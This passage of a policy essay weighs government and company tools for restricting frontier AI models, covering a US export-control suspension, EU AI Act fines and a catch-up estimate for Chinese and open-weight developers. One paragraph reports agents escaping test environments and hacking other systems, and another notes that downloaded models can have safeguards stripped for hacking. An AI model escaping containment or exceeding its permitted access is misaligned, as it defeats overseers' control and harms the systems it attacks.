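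Government orders can restrict releases more forcefully than companies' promises can. The US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for the vetted partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A government that wants to protect defenders' head start needs a more selective tool than a suspension of all access.

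Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. It might well pay that to stay ahead, so losing access to the European market is the more serious threat.

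Neither threat clearly applies to a model that a company keeps to itself. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, because both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU can delay a product but not the training of the model behind it. OpenAI's proposal, however, is about how capable models become, whether or not anyone sells them.

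### Whom company limits don't reach

All the companies that joined the White House meeting are American. Suppose they adopted a perplexity limit that cut their pace to 52%, while Chinese developers, about seven months behind, carried on at full speed. The Chinese developers would gain 0.48 months on them every month, and draw level after:

7 / 0.48 ≈ 15 months

From then on, Chinese developers would lead the frontier, and each advance would come seven months later than it would have without the limit. So the 21-month delay estimated above would shrink to seven months unless China takes part. An open-weight developer three months behind would catch up in about six months. Both the Chinese and open-weight developers would take longer to catch up if they depend on the leaders' models for training data.

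Company limits also don't affect models that people have already downloaded. Their users can remove the safeguards and train them further for hacking, and no one can recall the copies under a later agreement. The same is true of a stolen model, whatever its developer has promised. A government that builds its own system, or takes over a company's, would be bound only by its own law and by agreements with other governments.
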